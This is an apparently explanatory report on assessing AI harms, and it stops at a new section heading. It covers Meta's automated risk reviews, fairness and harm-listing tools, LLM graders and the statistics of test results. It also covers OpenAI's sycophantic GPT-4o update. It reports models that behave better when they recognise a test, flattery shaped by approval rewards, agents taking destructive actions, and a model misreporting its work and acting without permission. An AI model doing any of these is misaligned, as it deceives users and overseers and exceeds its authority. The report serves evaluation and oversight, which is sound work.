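Suppose 200 of 20,000 reviews involve a serious risk. A tool sends 2,000 reviews to people, including 180 (90 percent) of the serious ones. It clears the other 18,000, which nobody looks at before launch, and 20 of those involve a serious risk.

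The tool still does something useful. Serious cases make up 1 percent of all reviews but 9 percent of the pile that people read, and with the same number of staff, each review can take ten times as long. Whether the new process catches more than the old one depends on two rates:

share of serious risks caught = share the tool passes on × share of those that reviewers catch

| Process | Serious cases people see | Share they catch | Caught | Missed |
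|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 20,000 in a hurry | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| People review all 20,000 thoroughly | 200 | 95% | 190 | 10 |
| People review 2,000 with more time | 180 | 95% | 171 | 29 |
| People review 2,000, but job cuts use up the extra time | 180 | 80% | 144 | 56 |

If the old reviewers were rushed and caught 80 percent, the tool helps as long as reviewers now catch at least 89 percent of the cases it passes on. If the old reviewers were thorough, the tool makes things worse, because even perfect reviewers could catch only the 180 cases that reach them. The last row shows why the job cuts matter, since Meta cannot spend the time it saves on harder cases if it uses that time to reduce its payroll.

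Audits of the cleared projects would help, but they would have to be large because only one in 900 cleared projects is serious. If auditors checked a random 500 of them perfectly, they would have a 57 percent chance of finding no serious case, and could easily report that the tool was working well. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 2,500, which is more than people review in the first place. Auditors could check fewer if they concentrated on risky types of product, but they would then learn less about the rest.

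### Results reported in 2026

*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 2026) investigates a wider attempt to automate work at Meta. Under Project OT, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Meta laid off 10 percent of its staff in May 2026 but called off planning for a second round in November. Reporter Katie Paul worked from internal documents, posts and recordings and more than 20 interviews, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

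Meta had more problems to deal with, but the reported figures cannot establish whether automated risk reviews caused them. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40 percent, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70 percent. But changes to Meta's code also rose by 220 percent in a year, and the number of new or updated features that reached users rose by 36 percent. If all these figures cover the same period, incidents per released feature rose by only about 3 percent (1.40 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.03). Some of the problems also came from AI agents that took destructive actions inside Meta's own systems, which a product review would not necessarily have covered.

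A more specific case appeared in November, involving Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched for consumers in September. According to internal posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Muse had sent employees messages that seemed meant for other people. One employee received two bank balances although he had never discussed banking with Muse. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

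A privacy review should ask about a default permission of that kind, so an assessment should catch this kind of harm. The failure would be evidence against the automated process only if no expert reviewed Muse. Meta says it refers new AI products to senior experts when its existing requirements don't cover them, so people may have reviewed the permission and accepted it. In that case, the problem would lie more with the experts' judgement or authority than with the questionnaire.

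Meta's newer AI systems for content moderation make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations, according to a company statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees gave a much less favorable account of the same systems. Neither side's evidence applies to risk reviews, because a moderation system compares an existing post with a policy, and the user can appeal, while a risk reviewer has to anticipate how people might use or misuse a product that has not yet launched.

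### Figures that would settle the dispute

Protti's claims of better accuracy come without an error rate, and the critics have no rate of their own. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing:

- the number of reviews that finish without any person reading the file, for each type of risk;
- the share of automatically cleared projects that experts would have changed or stopped, based on a large random sample and on experts who do not know what the software decided;
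- the same share for projects that human assessors approved before 2025;
- how many launches the reviews delayed, changed or stopped each year, and how often a product team overruled a specialist;
- the number of serious incidents per thousand launches before and after the change.

Meta probably has part of the second figure already, since it audits automated decisions. The third is just as important, because without it nobody can tell which row of the table describes the old process. The comparison of incident counts has to cover all launches in each period. If Meta instead compared products that people reviewed with products that software cleared, the human reviews would look worse than they were, because people now get the riskier products.

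If the Irish headquarters has kept its own decision-making, Meta could also take features launched in both Europe and the United States and count how often the European review led to a change that the American one did not. Some of those changes would reflect stricter European law, and the rest would reflect risks that the American review missed.

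## What experiments show about tools that look for AI harms

Nobody outside Meta knows how many serious risks its automated reviews miss, but researchers have published the results of experiments on other assessment tools. Fairness toolkits calculate how differently a model treats groups of people. Some tools use a language model to list the harms a product could do, or to draft part of an assessment. Automated test suites send a model thousands of prompts, and a second model grades the answers. Most of the experiments measure how many problems a tool finds, or helps people find. They rarely follow a product to launch, so they provide little evidence of whether the findings changed the product.

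### Fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit is a code library. The user supplies a model's decisions, each person's group and, for some measures, what later happened to each person. The toolkit returns fairness metrics, numbers that describe how the groups differ, and usually offers algorithms for reducing the difference. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has more than 70 metrics and nine such algorithms. IBM recommends it only for decisions such as who gets a loan, where the groups are clearly defined. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research, is a similar library.

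The 2.5-point gap between men and women at the retail chain is the simplest kind of metric, a difference in selection rates. Dividing one rate by the other gives the impact ratio, which New York City's audits of hiring software use. Another metric, equal opportunity, counts only the applicants who would do the job well. Suppose 360 of the men and 320 of the women would do the job well, and the tool puts 216 of those men (60 percent) and 144 of those women (45 percent) in the top fifth. The same ranking then has a gap of 15 points. A toolkit can calculate both gaps correctly, but somebody has to decide which one matters. The chain could not calculate the larger gap, because it only sees the work of people it hired.

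In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners, all of whom had encountered fairness problems at work, try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. Each practitioner built a model to predict who needed extra tutoring, using data on about 650 Portuguese secondary school students, and then explored the toolkits while thinking aloud.

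Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered that this can make outcomes more unequal, because a model can often infer the missing information from other columns. At the retail chain, the problem was the employment gaps in the data, which would have remained after the applicants' sex was deleted.

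The toolkits also influenced what people chose to predict. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because both toolkits supported that better. Only two participants in the whole study questioned choosing what to predict based on what the software supported. The switch could affect who gets a tutor, since a model that only predicts pass or fail gives the same result for a student who will narrowly fail and one who will fail badly.

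The study had only eleven participants, who had half an hour to learn new software and may have hurried because they were in a study. But 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question in an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest solution at work too.

Toolkits have since become more common. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review reports that practitioners now use them in daily work and praise them for making fairness testing easier to start. But misuse has continued. The review cites a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every metric a toolkit offered without understanding what each meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. A team with 70 metrics to choose from can nearly always find a few that make its model look fair.

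### Language models that list harms

Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, many of whom have no training in computer science. It compares the developer's prompt with news reports about past AI incidents and shows those with the most similar text. A language model then suggests ways people might use the application, who each use would affect, and how it could hurt them. The developer can edit these suggestions or add others.

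In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether 42 such developers got better at listing possible harms without help. Participants first spent ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser unaided. They then had 25 minutes to list harms from a filter that detects abusive text, using Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a written guide compiled from existing resources. Finally, they spent ten minutes on an article summariser, again unaided. In this last task, the 14 people who had used Farsight listed on average 2.42 more harms than in the first, the 14 who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer.

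The participants kept some benefit after the tool was removed, but the researchers tested them in the same session, so nobody knows whether it lasts a month. It is also unclear whether the additional harms were important. Seven raters scored all the harms for likelihood and severity, and the averages did not change. But the raters barely agreed with each other. Their kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real improvement or decline.

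RiskLens, a newer tool, matches a product with past incidents in more detail. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, drew on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. A language model assigns each one a value for eight features, such as its field of use, its target users and the type of technology. In simplified form, the score for a product and an incident is

relevance = weighted sum of matching features + weight × similarity of the two descriptions

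The developer then gets the five highest-scoring incidents, with a generated story about how each could happen in the new product.

RiskLens learned its weights from 50,000 pairs that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. In the main evaluation, a language model compared RiskLens with a simpler method and preferred RiskLens 86 percent of the time. The researchers checked a sample of these judgements against people's, but the 86 percent figure still mostly shows that one language model's relevance ratings agree with another's. Feedback from 21 people who tried the tool was more useful. It led the researchers to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and local regulation. Until then, two products could count as a close match if enough of the original eight features agreed, even if one product was for children and the other for accountants.

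### How the lists compare with people's

In 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers compared people and software on the same product, a companion chatbot that users talk to as they would to a friend.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, started with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops without AI help. They then generated risks with several AI systems. One was a single model instructed to answer as an expert. In others, many copies of a model played people with a stake in the chatbot being assessed, such as a parent, a pharmacist or a policy maker, and passed their ideas to one another. Of the practitioners' risks, 108 (44 percent) matched a risk from any of the systems, so an organisation that used all of these systems but held no workshop would have missed the other 136.

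The comparison doesn't show how many good ideas the practitioners missed, because the researchers evaluated only the risks that matched. Their next experiment gives some indication. They asked 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, to work out the possible consequences of a list of risks. Five teams received risks from practitioners, and six received the same number from the simulated network.

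| Average risks per team | Started from practitioners' list | Started from AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Consequences of those | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| A further step on | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

With so few teams, chance could explain some of the difference. The teams with the AI list also found slightly fewer privacy and security risks. Still, the software seems to have been a better starting point for people than its own list would suggest. The researchers warn organisations not to present its output to auditors or regulators as if real stakeholders had been consulted.

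Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people brainstormed the risks of AI systems, some with an AI assistant and some without. For a companion chatbot, groups with the assistant listed 96 risks, against 80 for the others, and independent raters found the assisted groups' risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30). For software that allocates donor kidneys, groups with the assistant listed 46 risks and the others 42, and neither plausibility nor severity differed significantly. The researchers suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough about the subject to build on its suggestions. If so, it helps least with specialised systems, even though teams may especially want help with those.

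The risks people came up with themselves were also more systemic and longer-term, while the assistant's mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. This fits the 56 percent of practitioners' risks that had no match in the other study, but it fits less well with the success of the AI list as a starting point. The simulated parents and pharmacists may have given that list more variety, and people may then have worked out what each risk could lead to.

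The evidence on scoring harms is less encouraging than the evidence on listing them. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used estimates from experts and from language models to calculate how much damage criminals could do with AI. With the experts' estimates, the risk rose steadily as the AI became able to do harder tasks, but with the models' estimates it sometimes did not rise, which is hard to believe. In a small pilot, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), leading models regularly did badly at identifying the human rights issues in a case.

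Results also depend on which model a company uses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five suppliers on the same established form of hazard analysis and found that their thoroughness varied more than threefold. Newer models may do better at all of these tasks, but a company that changes supplier to save money could get a much shorter list of hazards without noticing.

### Automated tests and the models that grade them

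A team building an automated test suite first lists the kinds of failure it is worried about, such as giving instructions for a weapon or encouraging self-harm. A language model generates hundreds or thousands of prompts for each kind, and the system under test answers them. A second model, the grader, marks each answer as safe or unsafe using written criteria. The result is a failure rate, which the team can recalculate after every change to the system.

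That rate depends on the grader, so researchers check graders against people. Two such checks give quite different results.

| Study | Unsafe answers the grader missed | Safe answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |
| *SARSteer* (2025) | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a miss rate of 9.6 percent for its grader, but this divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers, including the safe ones. The grader missed about 13 percent of the answers that people considered harmful, mostly ones where the harm was subtle. In *SARSteer*, which tested models that work with speech and other sound, the grader tended to mark answers as unsafe because of their topic, even when the content was harmless.

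Errors of this size can distort a result badly when real failures are rare. The relation is

reported rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a system that never fails would still have a reported failure rate of about 14 percent, and one that fails 5 percent of the time would have a reported rate of about 18 percent. A team that knows its grader's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most teams either treat the grader's output as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb.

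Human reviewers are imperfect too, and a grader may be about as good as an ordinary one at recognising an openly dangerous answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.8 between graders' and people's severity scores on 80 examples, slightly higher than between one person and another. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, found moderate to good agreement, with a kappa of 0.64.

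AI graders seem weaker when grading requires expertise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI graders scored AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and gave every answer a higher score than the official committee did. They roughly agreed with the committee about style and language but overlooked many of the legal errors. One exam is limited evidence, but before a company uses a model to grade medical or legal advice, it should want to see a similar comparison with specialists.

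### What a clean result still allows

Suppose that a chatbot passes all 10,000 tests and that the grader made no mistakes. If the chance of a failure in each use is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95 out of 100 such runs would include at least one failure. A product with 10 million uses a day could therefore still fail about 3,000 times a day.

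| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. Whether 3,000 possible failures a day are acceptable depends on what they are. Most companies could tolerate 3,000 clumsy jokes a day, but not 3,000 wrong doses of medicine.

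The calculation also assumes that the tests are like a random sample of real use. There are several common ways for this to go wrong:

- **Repeated tests.** A model may produce the 10,000 prompts by rewording 200 situations 50 times each. If the wording makes no difference to the outcome, the team has really run 200 tests. The limit is then 1.5 percent, or 150,000 failures a day.
- **Missing users.** If 2 percent of real conversations are in languages that the tests leave out, the clean result gives no direct information about 200,000 uses a day.
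- **Missed failures.** If the grader catches only half of the subtle failures, the limit for those doubles to 6 in 10,000.
- **Models that recognise a test.** Some models can tell when a prompt comes from a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose that a model gives one harmful answer in 1,000 ordinary uses but none when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 percent of tests. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests then provide any evidence, and the chance that all of them pass is 37 percent. This model could easily get a perfect score and still give 10,000 harmful answers a day.

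Tests can also be harder than real use, for example when the prompts imitate determined attackers. A clean result is then stronger evidence about ordinary users than the formula implies. But the team needs records of real conversations to know whether its tests are harder or easier than real use, and it has none before a first launch.

### Harms outside the tests

More tests of the same kind cannot reveal a harm that nobody put on the list. Zhou and colleagues make this point about automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses. This method is very good at finding ways around a model's safeguards, but it starts from threats somebody has already defined.

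*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared the OWASP Top 10, a list of security weaknesses in applications that use language models, with a large collection of reported incidents. More than a third of the incidents that the researchers labelled, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list's scope. These included face recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. The list was never meant to cover such incidents, but a company that tested only for its ten weaknesses could get a perfect result for a product that discriminates.

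A list of harms taken from public complaints reflects only the people who complain in public. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to sort harms people described on Reddit, an online forum. It warns that the results probably under-represent older people, women and people who don't speak English, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American.

Even when a harm is on the list, the metric may not capture it. A team worried about bad medical advice might measure how often the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor. A chatbot that adds this recommendation to every answer would get full marks, even when the rest of the answer is wrong. Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the setting. The maximum dose of a painkiller is useful information for a nurse and possibly dangerous for a teenager in distress, but a grader that reads only the answer cannot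 tell these cases apart.

Harms that build up over time are especially hard to test for. A lonely user might ask a companion chatbot every evening whether their friends really like them, and get a kind reply each time. After three months, the user might have stopped seeing those friends and talk only to the chatbot. A grader that marked each of the 90 replies separately would find nothing wrong. Deng and colleagues' review reports that practitioners who work on conversational systems want tools that assess whole dialogues and detect emotional manipulation, which standard fairness libraries largely lack. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its tests despite a fault in how it treated users.

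Testers can have one model play a user for hundreds of turns, which may reveal that the chatbot being tested becomes more flattering or possessive. This simulation cannot show how the conversations affect a person's friendships or sleep. To measure those effects, a company needs to study real users over time, usually through a limited release.

### What the tools are good for

Without a tool, there is often no assessment at all. Before building Farsight, its designers interviewed ten people who wrote prompts for AI applications at Google. None of the six without a background in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts. In the survey that went with the toolkit study, only 5 of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Even a generic list of harms is an improvement for teams like these, and 32 of 39 respondents said they would look at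 a fairness toolkit partly to learn about the subject.

Tools also save time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study of clinical documents in which a language model cut evaluation time by 96 percent compared with human experts. If a person needs one minute per answer, 10,000 answers take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The same saving would reduce that to less than seven hours. A team with two weeks before launch could not do the work by hand, but it could run the automated tests several times and fix problems between runs.

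Repeating the same tests is useful even when the automated grader makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags about 14 percent of safe answers from both the old and new versions of a chatbot, the measured failure rates for both will be too high, but a large increase would still justify a closer look. Human reviewers get tired and change their standards, and few companies could pay them to reread 10,000 answers after every small update.

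Software can also check more possibilities than a small team can. A fairness toolkit can compare dozens of groups in seconds, and a language model can suggest people the builders forgot to consider. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the simulated parent identified the risk that a child would rely on the chatbot so much that they would not develop friendships. Researchers already knew about this harm, but the more technical roles in the simulation had not mentioned it.

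These are good reasons to use the tools early and often, but somebody still has to act on what they find. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of software for AI audits, concludes that audits do not guarantee accountability and calls for investment in standards and institutions as well as tools.

### When people trust the results too much

Precise numbers from software can look more certain than they are. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues summarise, data scientists used tools that explain a model's decisions with charts. They trusted charts they did not fully understand, and some used the charts to explain away suspicious behaviour in the model. The review found the same pattern in several studies from 2023 to 2025.

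Time pressure probably makes this worse. In workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, one participant said that the group became "less critical of what the tool said" when they turned to the assistant under pressure. This is a single comment, but it is worrying because many assessors report having too little time. The teams that most need a tool's help may also be the least likely to check its output.

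In the workshops, participants who assessed the companion chatbot with AI help found more risks than the others, yet they felt less anxious about the product (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more comfortable using or recommending it (2.74 against 1.97). Raters also judged their proposed safeguards more effective, so some of this confidence may have been justified, but nobody had built or tested those safeguards. An accountable owner who is reassured by a long list of risks and proposed fixes could sign off on a product too early.

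In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. This is a position paper about AI agents, not an experiment on risk assessors, but the concern applies to any company that lets software do the first review of every product. A junior assessor who has only ever confirmed a tool's findings gets little practice in finding harms the tool missed.

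A few simple habits would reduce these problems. Several workshop participants preferred to write down their own ideas before they opened the assistant, which keeps its list from limiting theirs. A team can have specialists read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. It can also add some answers known to be harmful to the test results and count how many the grader flags. If the grader flags 40 out of 50, the person who signs should know that it may be missing about one in five harmful answers of that kind.

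## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had become sycophantic, praising poor ideas and encouraging users' doubts, anger and rash plans. The update had done well in the company's tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway.

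OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### What changed in training

At this stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals rate each answer on things like correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the chatbot's memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had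 been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified formula with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality has a weight of 0.60 and approval 0.40, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6. The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on approval passes 0.50. Three changes that each add 0.04 to that weight would bring it to 0.52, but a team that tested each change separately would see no problem, because each alone would raise it only to 0.44.

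### What the checks showed

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | The versions that went to trial were among the highest scorers |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
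| Trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to come back daily |

No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its launch process.

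A sycophancy test might not have stopped the update either. OpenAI already had tests for deception and for hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

### The decision to launch

The version that did best in the trial was known inside the company as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

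The difference matters because managers can overrule a vague feeling more easily than a complaint that a model breaks the company's own rules. In both versions, the testers spoke up before the launch. OpenAI says it considered holding the update back based only on the testers' concerns, but launched it because of the positive signals from trial users, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

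OpenAI doesn't name the person who made that decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but the New York Times doesn't report who gave the final approval, so outsiders can't tell who was accountable. The product team had come to treat the share of people returning daily or weekly as an important measure, and HH did well on it.

### Why good numbers were weak evidence

The trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. If training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model more flattering, the flattering version will also score better in a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have made flattery easier to detect.

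The trial was also short. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel and only later regret not apologising. In an October 2025 paper listed in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and promotes dependence.

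It doesn't follow that a tester's unease should always outweigh good numbers. Suppose that 10 out of 100 updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10 and about 9 of the 90 sound ones. An update that worries the testers then has a 40 percent chance of being faulty (6 out of 15). A successful trial can change this figure in either direction:

| Type of fault | Faulty updates that users like | Sound updates that users like | Chance of a fault after unease and a good trial |
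|---|---|---|---|
| Users dislike it, such as broken answers | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Users don't notice it | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Users enjoy it, such as flattery | 90% | 60% | 50% |

A good trial result is a sound reason to overrule testers who suspect broken answers, but if they suspect flattery, the same result makes it more likely that there is a fault. Before weighing the trial results against its testers' concerns, OpenAI needed to ask whether the trial could have detected what they were worried about.

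In this example, stopping for every doubt would delay 15 updates, 9 of them sound. But OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at these rates it would have delayed fewer than one a year. The delay could also have been brief. Testers could have written 50 bad business plans, asked the old and new versions for an opinion on each, and counted how often each version praised the plans.

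### How OpenAI withdrew the update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. In one example in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

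Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the flattery. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

That is a fast response for a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI argues that real use helps it find subtle problems that its evaluations miss. This is a good argument, because no list of tests is complete and a months-long study before every update would also delay improvements. If a chatbot overpraises a joke about cereal, a correction three days later is probably enough.

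For other harms, a fast withdrawal is a poor substitute for finding the fault before launch:

- **Harms that cannot be undone.** A person who stops taking medication on Friday may be seriously ill by Monday. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 500 million weekly users would include 350,000 such people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their symptoms, but a faulty version can reach many vulnerable people in a weekend.
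- **Harms that users don't complain about.** In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These messages were a warning sign, but they read like praise. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The loudest complaints in April came from people who could see that the chatbot was flattering them, and they were probably not the ones most at risk.
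- **Harms that build up slowly.** In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but if heavy use does make people worse off, two days of monitoring would not show it.

A withdrawal also works fully only if the earlier version is sound. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The withdrawal ended the worst of the flattery within days, but GPT-4o remained the default until August, so users still had a flattering chatbot for about three more months.

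### Harm to users, and what the lawsuits allege

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not tie these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, so the cases are better evidence about GPT-4o and its earlier updates than about this launch.

One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH's release, and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI that August. A jury will consider sycophancy in the case, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

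Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more sued on October 14. The eight states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims and rushed from one model to the next without enough testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. California's attorney general also sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

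OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said no system can be perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

These are allegations, but the legal process may reveal documents that OpenAI has not published. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Such records might show who approved HH and exactly what the testers wrote.

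### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

In its May account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the trial results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and user trials;
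- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models early and comment on them;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the company's next default model on August 7, gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new main model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

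OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the evaluations scored answers the same way, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. This would repeat the weakness of the April trial, where training and testing relied on similar signals.

Outside tests are therefore useful. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

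In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and said the changes had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent.

That same month, Turley told all staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year, so OpenAI still had a commercial reason to allow flattery even after it began measuring it.

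The best evidence on the promise to block launches came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The bad result on deception helped to stop the release, whereas before the GPT-4o episode it would mainly have gone into OpenAI's record of progress.

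But customers also dislike a model that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to hold it back. Flattery is a harder case because users may prefer the faulty version, as they did in the HH trial. OpenAI would have to give up a model that was doing better on the company's own usage figures.

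## New York City's audits of hiring software

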